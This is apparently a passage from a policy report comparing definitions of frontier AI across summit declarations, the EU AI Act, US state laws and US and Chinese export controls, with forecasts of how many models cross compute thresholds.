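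The Forum has since adopted a broader test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". The model that led the field a year before signing scored 80, so P and Q pass, while R only equals it and fails. Q stops qualifying once P has been widely deployed for a year, and P stops qualifying three months later, when S has been widely deployed for a year. The Forum deliberately included models below the current state of the art so that more organisations able to contribute to its work could join.

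If "today" in the Bletchley wording means November 2023, the definition covers more models every year. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the leading model then, and if training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer could match it three years later with less than half a percent of the compute. The definition would then cover models from many small developers whom nobody at Bletchley had in mind.

All three texts refer to the most advanced "models", in the plural, without indicating how many. A generous reader could therefore include both P and Q and count anything that matches Q as frontier. In practice, people used the term loosely. The think tank CFG, explaining the Bletchley Declaration, listed ChatGPT, Claude, Dall-E 3 and Midjourney as frontier AI, although the last two only generate images. According to TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*, the companies that signed at Seoul included Cohere of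 Canada and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Neither had the world's leading model, so either they expected to build one or they did not read the definition strictly.

### What the signatories promised

Very little depended on the definition at Bletchley, because the countries did not promise to restrict any model. They agreed that frontier models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", as the UK government reported during the summit, and encouraged developers to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing the risks.

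The Seoul commitments went further. Companies voluntarily agreed to set thresholds for severe risks, publish safety frameworks and explain how they would keep their models within the thresholds. According to *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, they also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it.

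At the same summit, ministers from 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for when a model's capabilities would pose "severe risks" without safeguards, for example by helping someone to build biological or chemical weapons. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes this as the first such agreement. Such a threshold is absolute, since a model's ability to help with a weapon does not depend on how it ranks against other models. The Seoul texts therefore combined a relative definition of the models they covered with a plan for absolute limits on what those models could do.

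### Out of scope but no safer

These two ideas can conflict. Suppose P's developer finds that P could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and that no safeguard reduces the risk enough. Under the Seoul commitments, the developer must not deploy it. Three months later a rival releases S, and P no longer matches the most advanced model. Because the commitments apply only to frontier models, the developer could then release P without violating them, even though P is as dangerous as before.

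A company that argued this way in public would embarrass itself, and voluntary commitments rely on companies wanting to avoid that. States in a tense rivalry would have more reason to use the loophole and more legal staff to find it. Dropping P would make sense only if the danger had come from its lead over other models.

The strict Seoul reading is even more lenient on followers than on the leader. The leader can escape its duties for an older model by releasing a stronger one, but Q's developer has no duties on signing day and none after S appears. If it always stays three months behind the leader, it never has any, even if it publishes every model for anyone to download.

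### Leaders that outsiders cannot see or rank

The strict test also requires everyone to know which model is the most advanced. Suppose that S is finished by signing day but its developer uses it only internally for six months, as AI companies have disclosed doing with some of their strongest systems. If "the most advanced models" includes unreleased ones, P is out of scope from the start, but only S's developer knows this, so P's developer cannot work out its own obligations. If the phrase includes only released models, P remains in scope, and S is also in scope because it exceeds P. Outsiders must then rely on S's developer to test S and report the result.

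The Forum's current definition partly solves this problem by comparing each model with ones the public has used for at least a year. An outsider can therefore apply it to any released model. The developer of an unreleased model can apply it too, but nobody else can check the answer.

Even when every model is public, "most advanced" has no agreed measure. The example above assumed a single test score, but P might be better at programming and Q better at biology. Neither qualifies if a frontier model must match the best models at everything, but both do if it need only match them at something, and R might too if it translates well. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 beats o3 on pretraining loss but not on measured capability. The Forum allows either "conventional performance benchmarks or high-risk capability assessments", so a developer could pass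 on one and fail on the other.

### Why governments used it anyway

Despite these faults, the wording let governments agree quickly. The signatories at Bletchley included the United States and China. To agree on a number, they would have had to choose between compute and capability and decide who would measure it and how. A comparison with the best existing models let them start discussing the risks without settling those questions.

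A numerical threshold could also have become outdated. If the Bletchley countries had set one at 10^26 FLOP of training compute, it would have missed some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026. Their phrase still covers such models, at least when they are released. Nobody has had to revise it, unlike the supercomputer threshold, which American officials had to revise repeatedly. The EU's AI Act combines a similar phrase with a number.

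In 2026 the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, still used the Bletchley definition, including the word "today's", to describe the models that a new US government framework covers.

This definition is probably good enough for a declaration of shared concern, because signatories acting in good faith know roughly which systems they are discussing. An agreement to forgo frontier AI needs a more precise one, because a state that wants to build a particular model will look for a reading that permits it.

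### From Paris to Manchester

Later texts mostly kept the word "frontier" without defining it. The main statement of the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025 took note of the Bletchley and Seoul commitments but did not define frontier AI. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 emphasised access to AI and its economic benefits, and its declaration did not define the term either.

A US executive order of June 2026 instead called for classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities to identify "covered frontier models", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the administration does not plan to publish the resulting voluntary framework, so the public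 does not know the thresholds or which models are covered. Keeping the test secret makes it harder for developers to build models that score just below the threshold, but a secret test would not work in a treaty whose members have to check on one another. A test of hacking ability may also select different models from the Bletchley wording, since a model can be unusually good at hacking without leading the field in general.

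In September 2026, twenty-two leaders and ministers from countries including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The call does not define frontier models, but it asks UN members to consider an international institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This revives the absolute approach that ministers took at Seoul, though the call leaves the thresholds to be set later.

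Eight days later, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite its name, the accord concerns AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The signatories agreed to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check the controls, hire outside auditors and give a board committee oversight. The long excerpts in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) contain no definition of a frontier model. The accord can partly do without one because its duties fall on six named companies. A list of names is easy to apply, but it does not cover a seventh company that catches up. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*,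 welcomed the accord as a path to self-regulation but noted that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Nine governments and nine companies signed a separate Paris Declaration on 9 November 2026. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) says "developers of frontier models" are to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. They are also to have ways of shutting down models under their control, "including during training and internal use", which covers models that have not been released to the public. But the declaration does not define a frontier model, and although it cites the Seoul commitments, it does not adopt their definition. The signatories include Synthesia, which makes AI video tools, and Black Forest Labs, known for image generators. Under the Seoul definition, both could sign without taking on any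 duties as frontier developers. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the agreement lacked teeth.

Britain's proposed Manchester Compact is still an outline. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on it during Britain's presidency in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would commit them to keeping AI under human control, disclosing risks and incidents, letting independent experts check developers, and keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors. The announcement uses the term "frontier AI models" without defining it. The commitment to human control hardly needs a definition, because Burnham wants it to cover all AI systems. His main worry, AI that improves itself without human direction, also concerns what a system can do, regardless of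 how it compares with other models. Independent checks would need a definition, because governments would have to decide which developers must submit to them. One could come with the international standards that the UK's AI Security Institute plans to publish for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami.

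## The EU AI Act and American state laws: a relative idea with a fixed number

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines its top class of models in almost the same words as the summit texts. But the Act carries fines, so developers need a test they can apply before they train a model. The drafters kept the comparison with the most advanced models as the definition and added a fixed amount of training compute above which a model is presumed to meet it. American legislators adopted a fixed amount without the comparison.

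### How the AI Act classifies a model

The Act places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The word "recorded" is a small improvement on the summit wording because it seems to require that someone has measured the capability. A leading model that a company keeps secret therefore probably does not raise the standard for other models.

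Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Under the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, this total includes the compute for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

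A provider whose model is above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption by submitting arguments with its notification that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties stay in place.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what it must consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The Act presumes a high impact on the market if the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months.

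Suppose that in 2027 a small company trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about as much as GPT-4, and the model is far behind the leaders. The company must notify the Commission and argue that the model does not belong in the class. Article 3(64) supports that argument, but a lawyer could dispute whether being behind is a "specific characteristic" of the model. The word "exceptionally" also suggests that legislators did not expect dozens of successful rebuttals a year. Now suppose a rival matches the leaders with only 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Its model meets the definition and belongs in the class, but it used too little compute to trigger a notification, so the Commission or its scientists would probably have to identify it themselves.

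Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. According to Heim and Koessler, better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but cheaper computing is a reason to raise it, because it brings less wealthy developers into scope. The Commission can make the change by delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. As of December 2026, the Commission appears not to have changed the threshold or formally proposed doing so.

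### The American line at 10^26

The American threshold first appeared in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same figure in SB 53, its frontier AI law of September 2025.

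Under SB 53, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of how the model compares with others, as the National Law Review explains. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A legislative analysis by the California Assembly describes the transparency report required of smaller frontier developers as less stringent.

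New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 use the 10^26 figure, as does a bipartisan draft bill in the US House of Representatives.

California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting in 2027, and send recommendations to the legislature. The law firm Orrick noted in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that this does not guarantee that the thresholds will keep pace with training techniques. Unlike the department, the European Commission can change its threshold itself, but it has no date by which it must consider doing so.

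The revenue test partly substitutes for a relative definition. Legislators added it to avoid overburdening small startups, setting it first at $100 million, according to an earlier California Assembly analysis, and later at $500 million. As computing gets cheaper, more startups will be able to afford a training run of 10^26 operations, but the heaviest duties will still fall on large companies. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the think tank Reason Foundation, argues that the two thresholds together give the law a clear and narrow scope for now.

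But revenue is a poor guide to how advanced a model is. A well-funded laboratory with no product could lead the field and still earn less than $500 million. A treaty could not easily use a revenue test, because a government laboratory may have no revenue at all.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 added a cost test to the compute threshold. A model had to exceed 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million in compute. The amount of compute needed to meet a cost test rises automatically, because when the price of computing halves, $100 million buys twice as many operations. That version also covered models distilled from a frontier model (trained to imitate it) if the compute for the copy cost more than $5 million. A distillation rule can cover an inexpensive copy that falls far below any compute threshold, if officials can prove that it was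 distilled from a frontier model.

### How many models a fixed number covers

When EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, about four publicly known models were above it. A year later there were about two dozen. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses data on 296 notable models from 2017 to 2023 to forecast how many models will exceed the threshold by 2028.

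They first projected the world's total compute for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This rate averages two estimates, 3.4-fold from an analysis of chip supply and use and 6.3-fold from historical data, with three times as much weight on the lower one, a choice they call subjective. They then assumed that training released models would take 40% of the total in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to experiments and serving customers.

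To divide the training compute among models, they assumed that the largest run would take between 5% and 50% of each year's total. In the historical data, each tenfold step up in model size received about ten times as much compute, so models within a factor of ten of the largest get about 90% of the compute. They then drew individual models at random until the compute ran out, and repeated this 1,000 times to get the medians and 90% intervals below.

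| Year | Total above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | Total above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | Total above 10^27 FLOP by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 0 | 31 (23–39) |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) | 16 (7–31) |
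| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) | 15 (7–35) |

The fixed lines cover more new models each year, while the relative line covers 14 to 16 a year. The table makes this contrast look larger than it is, because the first three columns are running totals and the last counts only new models. In 2028, about 48 new models would exceed 10^25 FLOP, three times as many as the relative line covers. The running total still matters to a regulator who has to supervise older models for as long as people use them.

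The relative count also stays steady largely because of the assumptions. In the typical case, the largest run takes about 16% of the year's training compute, and models within a factor of ten of it together take 90%, or 5.7 times the largest run's compute. If those models average two-fifths of its size, there are about 14 of them in any year. If the largest run took only 5% of the total, there would be about 45, and if it took half, four or five. A relative threshold therefore keeps the count steady as compute grows, but not as more developers approach the top.

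A fixed threshold would have to be about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the AI Act's, to cover only 15 or so new models in 2028. Kumar and Manning suggest another method: a regulator measures the compute of the largest existing model every three months and covers any new model with at least a tenth of that compute. This is a hybrid definition with a very short review period.

The forecast's data omit many smaller models, so its medians probably undercount, especially for thresholds well below the frontier. Some key assumptions rest on only six or seven years of history. The intervals contain every observed count from 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak check because the model was built on data from those years. The counts also differ from the number of models the AI Act covers. Some models are available only in China, and the Act may not apply to image and video generators. But companies that substantially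 modify someone else's model may have duties of their own.

A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached similar numbers by a different method. Epoch AI projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time, and separately projected how many notable models developers would release. Its median projection was about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24 for the end of 2026. For 2030, the median was 235, with 61 if investment stalled and 528 if it boomed. The median number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest run was 11 in 2030, but it ranged from 3 to 56 across the scenarios, making it much less stable than the 14 to 16 in the earlier forecast.

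Actual counts are uncertain too. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, about what Kumar and Manning's figures would imply for that date. It could not rule out another 22, and it rated only nine of the 33 as high-precision. For many of the others, it inferred the compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. A regulator can demand the true figure from a developer, but treaty members trying to count a rival's models might have only such estimates.

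### Leading models below the line

A fixed number can also miss the models it was meant to cover. In early 2025, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger (Willison, 2025). Yet in December 2026 the company disclosed that most of that year's Claude models, including some at the frontier, had stayed below that figure, many of them considerably. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan argued that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even with no limits on the pace of its research. Developers would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

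Anthropic did not say which models were below the line. In the discussion that backslashN started, Vladimir Nesov, an outsider, guessed they included several versions of Claude Opus but not the larger Mythos and Fable models. Nesov also guessed that Fable 5 took perhaps 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods had since cut the compute needed by about a factor of three. If so, another developer using those methods could now match Fable 5 with almost exactly the amount of compute set as the American threshold.

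SB 53 requires a transparency report for each new frontier model. A Claude model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP does not count as one, so it needs no report even if it is the most capable model available. Anthropic is still a frontier developer if any of its models has exceeded the threshold, but a company whose models all stay below it has no duties under the law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed to a similar gap. DeepSeek's models were below the threshold, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models.

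A single compute threshold can cover too many models and still miss the best ones, because a model's capability depends on both the amount of compute and how well the developer uses it. Suppose training methods become six times as efficient each year. A slow developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP using two-year-old methods, and a leading developer trains one with 9 × 10^25 FLOP using the latest methods. The leader uses three-quarters as much compute but gets 36 times as much out of each operation, so its effective compute is 27 times as large. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would still cover only the slow developer's model.

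Setting the line relative to the largest run does not solve this problem, because it still measures only compute. In Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, the largest run was xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. A line at a tenth of that would cover GPT-4.5, at an estimated 6.4 × 10^25, but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 3.4 × 10^25. Yet 机器之心 reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140.5 on Anthropic's capability index, while GPT-4.5 scored 137. The line would also cover Google's Gemini Ultra, which was more than a year older than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In this example, one developer's large run was enough to raise the line above some very capable rival models. The example is only suggestive, because the compute estimates are rough and Anthropic tested its own models under more favourable settings.

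The same thing may have happened in 2026. A comment on *my picture of the present in ai* estimated that the largest models of the year, including Mythos, took about 10^27 FLOP. A line at a tenth of that would be 10^26, the same as the American threshold, and both would miss most of the year's Claude models. But the AI Act's lower threshold covers any Claude model above 10^25 FLOP. Because the Act's definition also compares capabilities, the Commission could designate a leading model that used even less.

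Anthropic's disclosure also casts doubt on the forecasts of model counts, which assume that growing compute budgets lead to larger training runs. If developers spend more of those budgets on experiments instead, fewer models than expected will cross 10^26 FLOP. The threshold would then be easier to administer, but only because it covered fewer of the leading models.

### Compute as a first filter

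Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a way to decide which models need closer scrutiny. Developers can easily calculate compute before training starts, and a cloud provider can confirm the figure without learning how the model works. Because compute tracks cost, a threshold mostly spares small companies. Tests of dangerous capabilities usually come too late to decide who must notify a regulator. Heim and Koessler think exceeding the threshold should trigger notification and evaluation, and the evaluation results should determine which safeguards a model needs.

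They accepted that a low threshold may cover harmless models and a high one may miss dangerous ones. A threshold's position relative to the frontier can also change without any amendment. In October 2023, the American threshold was above the frontier, and no publicly known model crossed it until Grok-3 in February 2025. This gave the government time to prepare for the next generation of models, but the threshold covered no publicly known model in the meantime. The EU threshold started roughly at the frontier, but Kumar and Manning expected 77 models to have crossed it by the end of 2026.

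The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute was a weak proxy for risk and that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that the link between compute and risk might weaken only gradually, and that regulators could adjust the number or add other measures. They also recommended counting only pretraining, since fine-tuning usually added about 1% more compute. Later developments have undercut both points. Reinforcement learning now accounts for much of the difference between models with similar pretraining. Anthropic's compute figures include it and are still below 10^26, so counting only pretraining would make them even lower.

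A first filter does more harm when it misses a dangerous model than when it covers a harmless one. The provider of a harmless model above the threshold knows that it is covered and has every reason to seek an exemption, but the developer of a dangerous model below the threshold has no reason to come forward, and the evaluations that would reveal the danger may never take place. This favours a low threshold with easy exemptions, or a low threshold that applies only to large companies. Anthropic recommends the second approach, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers.

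A draft federal bill with a 10^25 FLOP threshold was circulating in Congress by October 2026. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, attributed it to Anthropic and warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He also objected that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than their smaller rivals. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, about 100 times the threshold. Anthropic's disclosure four days after Sacks's remarks showed that some leading models were within a factor of ten of it. Sacks's worry about small companies is more persuasive because the model counts support it, though how far it applies depends on whether the final bill has a strong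 revenue test.

California may come to rely less on any definition of the frontier. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) reports that the state published recommendations in November 2026 for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to meet. The recommendations would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. To enforce such a cap, officials would have to find out what a company's models were doing in its own research, and they could not learn this from a count of training operations.

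## American and Chinese export controls: a fixed lead, a fixed line and exemptions for what is public

The EU and the American states set their thresholds to supervise developers at home. Officials who write export controls want to keep a rival country behind, so they have to decide how far behind is enough. Between 2022 and 2026, the US government tried fixed limits, a time lag, a cutoff date and an exemption for anything the public can download, sometimes combining several in one rule.

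### From a sliding scale to fixed limits

Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, explained the reasoning for the current chip controls in a speech at a technology summit on 16 September 2022 (Boston Global Forum, 2022). The United States had followed a "sliding scale", under which it was enough to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals, but Sullivan said it would now keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips. *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, described the speech as the administration's most explicit statement yet of its shift on investment and export controls.

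The sliding scale defined the permitted level by how far it lagged behind the leader's products, so that level rose as those products improved. The new doctrine sought a lead "as large as possible" but specified no lag that an exporter could apply to a shipment, so the Commerce Department wrote fixed limits. If a limit stays fixed while the frontier advances, the lead grows without any further decision.

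In October 2022 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring a licence to send China any chip that reached two thresholds. The first was a processing performance of 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips working together. Nvidia's A100, its leading AI chip of 2020, scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

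The controls covered only chips that met both limits, so Nvidia needed to get under only one. Its A800 matched the A100's processing performance but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was a similar version of the newer H100, and its processing performance was more than three times the limit. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

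The Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the data-exchange limit in October 2023, and its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) restates the limits that replaced it. A chip falls into the stricter class if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The density limit stops manufacturers from splitting one powerful chip into several small ones that each have a TPP below 4,800. The second class covers weaker chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

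Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. These were about 1% and 9% below the second class's limits. The H20 also had faster memory than the H100, which makes it good at running finished models, and the limits did not count memory speed. Supercomputer makers had less reason to design down to a threshold, because the government usually raised it within a few years. Manufacturers have a lasting reason to design just below a threshold that officials intend to leave alone.

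### Selling older chips

In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales of the H20 by requiring a licence. It reversed the decision three months later, as Becher reported in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. His argument relied on another sliding scale, based on a chip's rank rather than its generation.

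President Trump went further in December 2025, announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, though not its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. The H200's TPP of about 15,800 is more than six times that of the H20 and more than three times the limit of 4,800. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

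The rule that followed, in the Federal Register (2026) of 15 January, kept the TPP limit of 4,800, but officials now decide some applications for chips above it case by case instead of presuming a refusal. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Officials may have chosen 21,000 to fit AMD's MI325X, which the rule gives as an example and which has a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, is above that threshold, with a TPP of 36,000.

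A chip also qualifies only if it was on sale in the United States when the rule came out. This requirement blocks the tactic behind the H20. A new chip that Nvidia designed for China with a TPP of 20,999 would not qualify, although the more powerful chips of 2025 would if they met the same limits.

A developer can make up for any lag measured in chip generations by buying more of the older chips, though this uses more electricity and is less efficient. Two or three H200s, for example, have the TPP of one B200. The January rule therefore limits quantity too. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received. If officials count all shipments to date, as the word "aggregate" in the rule suggests, the quota stops growing once American customers switch to newer chips.

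Exporters must also certify that the sales will not delay American orders, have an independent US laboratory test the chips, and list users in China and several other countries who will access the chips remotely.

Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a podcaster in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". Opponents of chip sales to China wanted to deny Chinese developers computing power and preserve the American lead. Much of the disagreement is about how soon China can make enough comparable chips itself. If it can do so soon, refusing to sell achieves little and American firms lose a market, which is the reasoning behind the foreign availability test in older export law. Otherwise, each H200 sold adds to what Chinese developers can train.

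In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Deliveries were low even though the United States was permitting sales. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that more buyers had received licences, and The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster. In its third quarter, Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. In November it announced that it was no longer shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

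As of December 2026, the 2023 performance limits still determine which chips need a licence. The case-by-case policy for the H200 appears to remain in force, though Nvidia is not using it, and applications to sell more powerful chips to China still face a presumption of refusal. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, exporters also need a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that they know will provide more than 12 million TPP, the power of about 760 H200s, to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The limit applies to the total across linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing a customer's chips among them.

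### A threshold tied to the best open model

The Biden administration tried to control trained models as well as chips. In January 2025, days before leaving office, it issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which required a licence to export the weights, or trained parameters, of any closed model (one whose developer does not publish the weights) trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies based in the United States and 18 partner countries and territories could use an exception if they met security conditions, while applicants elsewhere faced a presumption of refusal. The model controls applied only to the weights, so foreigners could still use the models over the internet.

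The Bureau chose 10^26 partly because it judged that restricting smaller models "would be ineffective". Their weights were already on computers around the world, and foreign suppliers offered similar models. Government experts also expected the next generation, at about 10^26, to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

Open-weight models needed no licence at any size. The Bureau knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations and judged that, for now, the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks. It also exempted closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model", reasoning that nobody would steal a closed model when a better one was freely available. An earlier report by NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, made a similar distinction, recommending audits especially for closed models that outperform advanced open ones.

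The operative wording, in a note to the control list, exempts any model trained with fewer operations "than the number needed to train" one that is "as capable, according to an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", as the most advanced published model. The threshold is therefore 10^26 operations or that number, whichever is larger.

If the best open model had taken 4 × 10^25 operations to train, the threshold would have been 10^26. If another company had then published a model that took 3 × 10^26, closed models below that figure would no longer have needed a licence. Each stronger open release would have raised the threshold without any amendment. It would also have raised a separate allowance for further training. A developer could have trained published weights further and kept the result private without a licence, provided the extra training used no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or a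 quarter of N, whichever was higher. With N at 3 × 10^26, the allowance would have been 7.5 × 10^25.

The note does not specify whose training methods determine the number of operations "needed". Suppose an open model was trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and a closed developer whose methods are twice as efficient trains a model with 2 × 10^26. The closed model outperforms the open one, so the Bureau's explanation implies that it needs a licence. Yet it is exempt if the number "needed" is the 3 × 10^26 that the open developer used, and loses the exemption only if the number is the 1.5 × 10^26 that the more efficient developer would need. The Bureau itself had observed that private advances in method let closed developers get more from the same compute.

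Under the second reading, the threshold could also fall. With efficiency rising sixfold a year, the number of operations needed to match the open model would drop from 3 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 within a year, and the threshold would return to 10^26 unless someone published a better model. Exporters could classify their own models or ask the Bureau for a ruling, and the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy could issue technical opinions.

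For chips, the Framework brought back the kind of lag that Sullivan had rejected, although China stayed under the stricter rules. The Bureau set quotas for approved data-centre companies in most other countries "approximately 12 months, or one generation, behind" the computing clusters it expected the most advanced models to require. The quota for each company in each country rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5.06 billion in 2027, or from about 40,000 H100s to 320,000. Because the Bureau based the quotas on a forecast, companies could plan ahead, but the real lag would have exceeded a year if American developers had built faster than it expected.

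Officials never enforced the Framework, so nobody learned how its open-weight clause would work. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Framework, called the policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said it wanted to keep the United States ahead in AI, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster reports that industry and partner governments had also protested. The Framework stayed legally in effect until the November 2026 rule removed most of it, including the control on model weights.

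The US government has kept the distinction between open and closed models. Tech Brew reports that the administration's unpublished plan for reviewing models' hacking abilities covers only closed "state-of-the-art" models. According to Forkast, the plan is not meant to restrict open models after their release. The government has also acted on particular models without a general threshold, issuing an export control order on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026.

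### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of the core technology in large models trained on key sensitive national data and in AI agents that serve national defence, core government affairs or key information infrastructure. The draft also covers methods for designing AI chips in stacked layers.

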